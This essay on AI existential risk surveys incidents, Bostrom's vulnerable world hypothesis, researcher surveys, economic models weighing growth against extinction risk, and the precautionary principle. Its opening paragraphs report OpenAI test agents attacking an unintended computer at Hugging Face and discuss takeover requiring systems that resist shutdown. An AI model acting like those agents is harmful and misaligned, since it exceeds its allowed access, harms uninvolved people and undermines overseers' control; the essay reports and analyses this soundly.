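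These incidents support the claim that developers cannot yet reliably control their systems. In each case, software did something its developer had not intended, to people who had never agreed to take part in a test. The Hugging Face attack also shows that an agent can cause trouble without a grand or hostile goal. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) connects the attack to safety researchers' old worry that a system may use illegal or dangerous means to pursue a goal people gave it.

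The incidents fall well short of proving an existential risk. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, so attacking the wrong computer was a much smaller step for them than it would have been for a system meant to book flights. The agents' aim was narrow, no one died, and people stopped them. A takeover would require systems that are much more capable, keep resisting attempts to shut them down, and can gain lasting power in the physical world. None of the incidents involved all three. An accelerationist could even call them a success for ordinary engineering, since the companies found the faults and began to fix them, but, as with Kurzweil's computer viruses, this way of learning works only if people survive the accidents.

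### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the 2019 paper that Thiel attacked at Oxford, makes a more general case for oversight. It compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care, and it has no way to put a ball back.

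His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Nothing physicists knew in 1933 ruled this out. A government might close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would get out, and among millions of people some would be willing to destroy a city.

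The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define this condition. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way of making governments cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. That would be far worse than either world war but well short of extinction.

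He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could bring it about:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
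| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI could fit more than one row. A model that let anybody design a pandemic virus would belong in the first. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible case of 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

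Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. Ending technological development entirely would work in theory, but he thinks it is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not help much against Type 1 dangers, since a handful of destructive people may be enough to cause a catastrophe. He estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The other two ways are policing that can stop almost any individual from preparing mass destruction, and global governance that can make states cooperate. He concludes that these two together would protect against most of the dangers.

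To show what such policing might involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom does not recommend this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives one reason for more surveillance and global governance, but offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of reasons. He suggests much more modest practical steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and limiting the manufacture of DNA to a few closely monitored suppliers.

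At Oxford, Thiel read out Bostrom's four remedies almost word for word, but introduced them as things you need to do to stabilise the world. Bostrom had listed them as theoretical possibilities and argued that the first two had limited promise. Thiel joked that reducing the variety of human motives conflicted with universities' enthusiasm for diversity, without mentioning that Bostrom had largely dismissed the idea. The two men are also closer on stagnation than Thiel let his audience believe, since both regard a permanent end to progress as a disaster.

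Thiel had better grounds for alarm about policing and world government, because these are enormous powers to build against a danger that may not exist. Bostrom does say that only these could protect civilisation in general, and that the surveillance system might have to exist before the danger appears. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would suffice.

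### The danger of tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show that another way was better. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further, arguing that he offers no way to keep a global state loyal to its task. Its rulers could enrich themselves while exposing everyone else to catastrophe, and they would have good reason to develop the most destructive weapons for their own use and to stop anyone else from developing defences. This worry is plausible, since twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens with far weaker tools.

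Bostrom replies that a system designed in calm times, with safeguards, might prevent a much worse one built in panic after a disaster. The safeguards might, for example, require several independent bodies to give permission before anyone could use the system. That could help, but a government that controls the police may be able to abolish the safeguards.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If worldwide surveillance cut the chance of devastation from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but added a 15 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, only someone who thought devastation at least about twice as bad as tyranny should accept it. If the added chance of tyranny were 3 per cent, most people probably would accept it. Thiel and Bostrom could disagree about the chance of tyranny even if they agreed on everything else.

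As long as only a few companies can train the most capable models, the case for overseeing them does not depend on accepting surveillance of people's homes, because auditors would be reading the companies' test results. Developing AI without oversight also carries a risk of tyranny, because it could give a government or a company the means to watch and control people. In the Delphi study, the centralisation of power was among the five risks that experts still rated above 10 per cent after practical countermeasures.

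### The case against extinction

Richards and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why extinction is unlikely. They say one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that current AI does none of these to people. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise that it needs human beings and try to preserve them. They also compare the argument for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is. If any chance of an infinitely bad outcome outweighs every other concern, we should stop all AI research and bomb the data centres.

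The argument from dependence holds only while AI systems need people, and even then it does not rule out a loss of human control. A system that needed human workers might keep them alive without leaving them in charge, as farmers do with cattle, and definitions of existential risk usually include a permanent loss of control. The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is tiny. Richards and colleagues mention asteroids as a low-probability danger on which society rightly spends little. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. A 1 per cent risk from AI would be ten thousand times greater, which is enough to take it seriously without assuming infinite stakes.

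Their concern about priorities is more practical. Legislators and researchers have limited time, and rules written for an imagined superintelligence may do little about surveillance or biased decisions. A limit on publishing models, for example, might reduce the risk of a runaway system but also make it harder for outsiders to examine AI or compete with the largest companies. They want research on extinction to continue, but with lower priority than better-established problems. The studies Häggström cites suggest that attention to one kind of harm need not reduce attention to the other.

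In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. In their view, a system with badly chosen aims would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

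This argument works better for products than for tests inside AI companies, because nobody decided to trust OpenAI's agents with access to Hugging Face. Still, breaking into a website is far from running a power grid, and organisations change slowly, which gives society time that many forecasts of catastrophe leave out.

The disagreement is hard to settle because so much of it concerns the future. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The optimists and pessimists differed mostly over what AI will be able to do and what would cause what, and rarely over current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the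 finding fits the published arguments well.

### What AI researchers expect

Several people inside the industry gave alarming estimates of the risk from AI in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects some of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Irving put it at about half, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

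These people know the systems well, but they are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Palisade Research, a non-profit that largely agrees with Coxon, interviewed Irving as part of a series. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, used a broader sample in its fourth survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

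One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The average was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high estimates. Across three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. The question combines extinction with loss of power, so the answers don't show how likely people thought extinction alone was.

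Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions assumed a doomer's view of AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that differently worded questions produced similar results, and that 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. But that figure excludes Dietterich and everyone else who never started it, and nobody knows whether those who didn't respond worry more or less than those who did.

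Wording certainly mattered elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. They gave 2098 as the date when machines could take over every occupation. The questions are similar, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The survey also included few people from frontier developers, which now publish less, and it predates the incidents of 2026.

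So the survey is weak evidence about the size of the risk, but much better evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few activists. Extinction is not researchers' greatest worry, however. About 83 per cent thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

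The researchers also did not agree that AI should slow down. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. They were much less divided on safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more of it.

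## Weighing growth against the risk of ruin

Slowing AI development could carry risks as well as reduce wealth, because a society that stops developing a technology remains exposed to the dangers it already faces, including some that the technology might have removed. Several economists and philosophers have tried to weigh the risks of developing AI against these existing dangers and the benefits of growth.

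### Why standing still is not automatically safe

The writer Lewis Anslow calls it a fallacy to treat technological stagnation as safer than acceleration. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post that takes up his point, attributes the mistake to assuming that society will stay the same if technology does. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more use of coal. If AI development stopped today, people would still use existing models to spread disinformation and automate jobs, without the later productivity gains that might have paid to support people who lost work. The post accepts that stasis is sometimes safer, but argues that both choices carry risks that need to be compared.

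A distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the comparison easier. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. A transition risk (Bostrom called it a step risk) comes from moving to a new condition, and people run it once. A family living on a volcano faces a state risk every year it stays and a transition risk when it drives away over an icy road. Waiting for the ice to melt makes sense only if the volcano is likely to stay quiet that long.

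Suppose a civilisation has a yearly chance d of destroying itself through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or something similar. It can move to very advanced AI at once, or wait T years while researchers make the move safer. If p is the risk of the move when it finally happens, then

Survival = (1 − d)^T × (1 − p)

| Yearly background risk (d) | Delay (T) | Risk of the transition (p) | Chance of survival |
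|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 10% | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 20 years | 6% | 92.1% |
| 0.1% | 20 years | 9% | 89.2% |
| 0.5% | 20 years | 6% | 85.0% |

A twenty-year delay is justified only if research lowers p enough in that time. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, p must fall below about 8.2 per cent. If it is 0.5 per cent a year, p must fall to about 0.5 per cent, which would mean almost eliminating the danger. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) imply a background risk closer to 0.1 per cent. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six and AI's part at one in ten, which leaves a little under 0.1 per cent a year for everything else.

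*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) makes the same kind of comparison for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Its rule is to keep waiting until the yearly proportional improvement in safety is no larger than the background risk. In the example, if p has reached 6 per cent and another year of research would lower it only to 5.95 per cent, the chance of a successful move rises by about 0.05 per cent, which is less than the 0.1 per cent background risk of waiting another year.

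Under a permanent halt, the background risk continues indefinitely. At 0.1 per cent a year, a civilisation has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, so people who want to give up advanced AI for good need some other way of lowering that risk. However, the formula assumes that successful AI removes the background risk. If nuclear war stays just as likely afterwards, the civilisation faces the same yearly risk whether it waits or not, and waiting does not reduce its chance of survival.

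### How much risk growth is worth

Survival is not the only thing at stake, since faster growth would make people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth running for that. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford who studies growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g of 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it, and should continue as long as

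v(c) < g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 10, and people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times what they consume.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

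| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should switch the AI off immediately in all three cases.

Jones also considered a danger that people run once, when they adopt the AI. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below

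δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

He assumed that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the highest acceptable risk is about 35 per cent when γ is close to 1, 4.9 per cent when it is 2 and 1.9 per cent when it is 3.

Even infinite wealth would not change the last two figures much. When γ is 2, an average American's well-being in the model is 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Infinite wealth therefore adds one unit, which would justify a risk of one in seven if the alternative were to stay at 6 forever. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver most of that unit anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent. Growiec and Prettner reached a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) for a risk that builds up as the economy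 grows but stays below some ceiling. When γ is above 1, the planner in their model tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Longer lives make a much larger difference. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent when it is 3. A second car is worth less than the first, but extra years of life don't lose value in this way in Jones's model. For each person, a lower chance of dying from cancer can also offset a higher chance of dying from AI. The economic case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on medicine. It weakens if less dangerous AI systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could produce the same cures.

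Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does nothing for health, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 per cent. The 91 per cent figure depends heavily on the numbers Jones chose. The model's discount rate, after allowing for births and deaths, is 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much. In a different example, where the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, Jones found a limit of 50 per cent.

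### What safety is worth

Jones took the danger as given in those models, and noted that it might be best to delay AI while investment in safety reduced it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, instead assumed that somebody will build advanced AI, and asked what share of GDP, s, people should spend on making it safer. His answer was

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

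Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, about 180 times what a person consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, which Jones considered cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend nearly 1.8 per cent of GDP.

Jones's main calculation gave a far larger figure of 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk of extinction over those ten years from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. It assumed that no amount of money could remove half of the original risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. Nearly two-thirds of the simulations justified spending at least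 1 per cent, but in a third the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In the main calculation, the best amount also falls to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as assumed.

One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, more than companies worldwide invested in AI in 2024. AI safety is such a small field that most of that money would have to fund research that does not yet exist. Jones supports his figures by noting that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. This shows that people will pay a great deal to avoid death, but it is weaker evidence about AI. People knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of alignment research reduces the risk of extinction.

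Jones's main calculation justifies this spending without counting future generations. Including one future generation, as large as the present one, raises the result from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They warn against basing the policy on longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, because the same argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and a democratic government could not act on it.

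### Growing through the danger

In Jones's models, stagnation is perfectly safe because only the use of AI creates a risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that if dangerous technologies already exist, further development can lower the total risk.

The argument began with Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, supposed that a society divides its workers and scientists between making things to consume and making life safer. In simplified form, the danger each year is

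Risk = k × C^ε / H^β

C is total consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and k is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety output lowers it. If the exponents are equal, doubling both C and H leaves the risk unchanged. If ε is 2 and β is 1, society must quadruple its safety output each time consumption doubles to keep the risk unchanged.

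A poor society spends little on safety because it needs food and housing more. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it moves workers and scientists into safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this shift a "pivot to safety" and finds it consistent with the growth of health spending, which in the United States rose from about 5 per cent of GDP in 1960 to about 18 per cent now. Because of this shift, the yearly risk of ruin rises at first and later falls. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", with the technology to destroy itself but too little wealth to spend heavily on safety. He argued that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", because faster growth would raise the risk for a while but bring the decline forward.

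Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) added a second reason for speed, which does not require anyone to spend more on safety. A society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A dangerous period with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year carries about an 18 per cent chance of disaster if it lasts 100 years, and about 9.5 per cent if it lasts 50. They concluded that acceleration usually raises the total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if advancing is itself dangerous. In the 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high, so a society growing more slowly could become both richer and safer by speeding up.

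Accelerationists can use this result only with care. Trammell and Aschenbrenner were considering an acceleration of all technology. A race to build more capable AI speeds up one technology, and safety work may not keep up with it. AI may also be the exception they allow for, since much of its danger could come from the first launch of a system that nobody can control. If so, developing AI twice as fast would not halve the risk.

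Rich societies may not turn to safety in time. Health care mainly protects the person who receives it, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it, so each country has a reason to leave the spending to others. In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter noted that countries may keep building dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Another, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, pointed out that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and will peak very high later. The same commenter suggested that society could spend a larger share of its resources on safety without changing the rate of growth. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in an early draft that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research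 brings rapidly diminishing returns.

### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can be useful even if nobody makes the technology safer in the meantime, because people may find out how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises growth in many industries but might cause a disaster, and nobody knows at the start whether it will. Jones notes in his review of related work that delay can be worthwhile because the costs are partly irreversible. Some industries that adopt the technology might be unable to go back after a disaster.

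A simple version of the learning uses Bayes's rule. Suppose people initially believe with probability q that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster with probability λ each year. After t years without one, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen to

q(1 − λ)^t / [q(1 − λ)^t + 1 − q]

If q is 20 per cent and λ is 10 per cent, ten years without a disaster lower the probability from 20 to about 8 per cent. The best policy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. They also found that a technology promising faster growth may need to be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do grows with its productivity. Without regulation, companies adopt it too quickly because other people bear part of the harm.

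The reasoning applies better to AI in hospitals or banks than to the most capable models. Ten safe years with one kind of diagnostic software are good evidence that the software is safe. But frontier developers replace their models every few months, so a safe year with this year's model may be weak evidence about next year's.

### Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He argues that the launch is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

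His first calculation treats the choice as now or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33 per cent.

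Bostrom then lets people wait while research reduces the danger. The best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In this equation p₀ is the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results, among others:

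| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, people die waiting while the risk barely falls, and a short delay is enough if research quickly removes most of the risk. Valuing later years less than earlier ones usually favours waiting in this model, because it reduces the value of a very long life. For example, a 3 per cent discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years when the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by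 1 per cent a year.

These delays are much shorter than the survival example suggests, because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths during the wait as a harm. About 2.5 per cent of people die each year in his model, whereas the background risk of extinction in the example was 0.1 per cent. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should use the smaller number. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay then rises from 8 months to about 29 years. The forecasts and the pace of research are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from whether one values the survival of present individuals or of the species. Bostrom made the case for the species in 2003, when he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

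His more detailed models distinguish the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and launching it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for a few months or years, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work underground, lose public support by coming too early, or become a permanent ban. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

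In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and Bostrom argues that older people have more to gain from an early launch than younger people. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, expected people to quote the paper's surgery comparison in favour of speed and forget the many moral and practical problems its calculation leaves out.

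One of those problems is consent, since a patient chooses surgery for herself, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for eight billion people. Another is that the 97 per cent risk could also be read, as Bostrom notes, as the share of humanity that dies. On the simplest version of his model, a launch certain to kill 96 people in 100 would therefore be worthwhile if the rest lived for 1,400 years, though most people would call it an atrocity. Jones's models also treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree.

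Whether or not Bostrom's results are good ethics, they may describe how some people will behave. Binder found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger gambles with AI than humanity as a whole should. He concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because a selfish developer who can cut the risk from 60 to 20 per cent may then decide to launch.

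### Guesses as inputs

Nobody knows the numbers that go into these models. Jones calls the yearly risks in his first model "completely made up", yet raising the risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the model's recommendation from running the AI for forty years to switching it off today. No forecast is nearly precise enough to choose between them. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly how much to spend on safety. Mistakes in the calculations are also hard to notice when there is no known answer to check them against. Houlden (2024), who extended Jones's model to include pauses for safety work, reported the following year that an error in his code had affected the results for the best length of pause. The corrected code favoured some pause in cases where the original had not.

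The models are more useful for finding out what an argument depends on. In Jones's model, for example, if γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth is worth a risk of only about 7 per cent. Anyone who accepts that range for γ, accepts the median estimate of 10 per cent from AI Impacts' survey and treats a permanent loss of human power as equivalent to extinction therefore cannot justify the gamble by pointing to economic growth. They would need to argue that AI will greatly lengthen lives and that safer methods would not do so nearly as soon.

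People who want delay also have to justify it. In the survival example and in Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile only if the danger falls fast enough in the meantime. If the background risk is real, a pause during which researchers learn nothing makes things worse. An advocate of a five-year pause should therefore say what researchers would do during it and how anyone could tell that the pause had worked.

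## Precaution as a rule for public policy

Governments must decide what to allow even when nobody can reliably estimate the danger. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. Under the weaker rules, lack of proof of harm is no reason to postpone protection, while the stricter ones require innovators to prove safety first. Andreessen's manifesto lists the principle among the enemies of technology, but many objections to it apply only to the stricter rules.

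### Three versions

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not postpone cost-effective protection merely because they lack "full scientific certainty". They may still do nothing if the protection costs too much.

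A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners went further in 1998, at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious. It calls for precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it does not mention cost. It also puts the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Howard's *Eight Tenets of Precaution* treats the burden of proof as a separate tenet, so a person can accept the call for early action and reject the reversed burden. Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) specifies that the proponent has to prove the activity is harmless.

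The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out when and how to apply the principle. Officials must first identify a possible harm, and scientists must evaluate it as fully as they can. The principle applies if the evidence still does not establish the risk with enough certainty. Politicians then decide whether to act. If they do, the measure must be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, fit with earlier measures, and rest on a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and not acting. They must also review the measure as the science improves, and must not aim for zero risk.

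The European Union had already acted this way in 1996, when it banned exports of British beef because "mad cow" disease might have been infecting people. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban two years later, ruling that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent.

| Version | What triggers action | What follows | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
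| Rio, 1992 | A threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures | Not stated |
| Wingspread, 1998 | A threat of harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, after a look at the alternatives | Whoever proposes the activity |
| European Commission, 2000 | A possible harm that scientists have evaluated but cannot pin down | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion to the level of protection sought | The company for drugs, pesticides and food additives; otherwise decided case by case |

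EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's policy, explains that outside those three groups of products, consumers usually have to show that something is dangerous.

Nobody can prove that a frontier model is harmless, so the Sierra Club's version of the precautionary principle would effectively ban such models. But the Commission counts funding a research programme as a precautionary measure. By that standard, AI safety research is a precaution that doesn't prohibit anything.

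### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strong version of the principle forbids any step that might do serious harm until someone shows it is safe. But every option might do serious harm, including regulation and doing nothing, so this version forbids them all. Closing a reactor prevents a meltdown but may lead to more deaths from coal smoke. Withholding an AI system that designs molecules might stop a poisoner but also deprive patients of a cure.

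Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. A vivid accident comes to mind easily, losses hurt more than missed gains, and many people assume that nature is benign. He accepted weak versions such as Rio's but thought them close to trivial, since no sensible person demands certainty before acting. But cigarette makers demanded something like it for decades, insisting that nobody had proved the link between smoking and cancer, and a rule against that excuse would have been useful.

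A defender of the Wingspread Statement could answer Sunstein that the burden of proof falls on the person who proposes an activity, and that a regulator who blocks an activity isn't proposing one. This answer removes the contradiction, but only by ignoring the harm that the regulator may do.

The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a better answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that anyone applying the principle must first specify how severe a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to justify a precaution. The precaution must then be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. It must not itself threaten a harm that meets the same standard, and it must be the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

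Suppose a government decides to act against anything that could kill a million people, provided scientists have a credible account of how, and a new AI model can help design viruses. Filtering virus data out of the model's training data passes the consistency test, because nobody has a credible account of how the filter could kill a million people. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might fail the test if there were an equally credible account of a pandemic that only such AI could have stopped. If filtering the data and banning this one model would both work, efficiency favours filtering.

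Steel's requirement shows that precaution need not forbid everything, but it doesn't specify which accounts are credible. If officials set the standard for credibility low enough, precaution again forbids every option, which was Sunstein's objection.

### Learning by mistake

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, attacked precaution on different grounds in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people learn what is safe mainly by trying things and correcting their errors, so a rule against trying anything without a guarantee of safety also prevents them from learning which dangers are real. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he generally preferred resilience to spending heavily to prevent particular predicted harms, because many predictions turn out to be false and the money is then unavailable when something unexpected happens.

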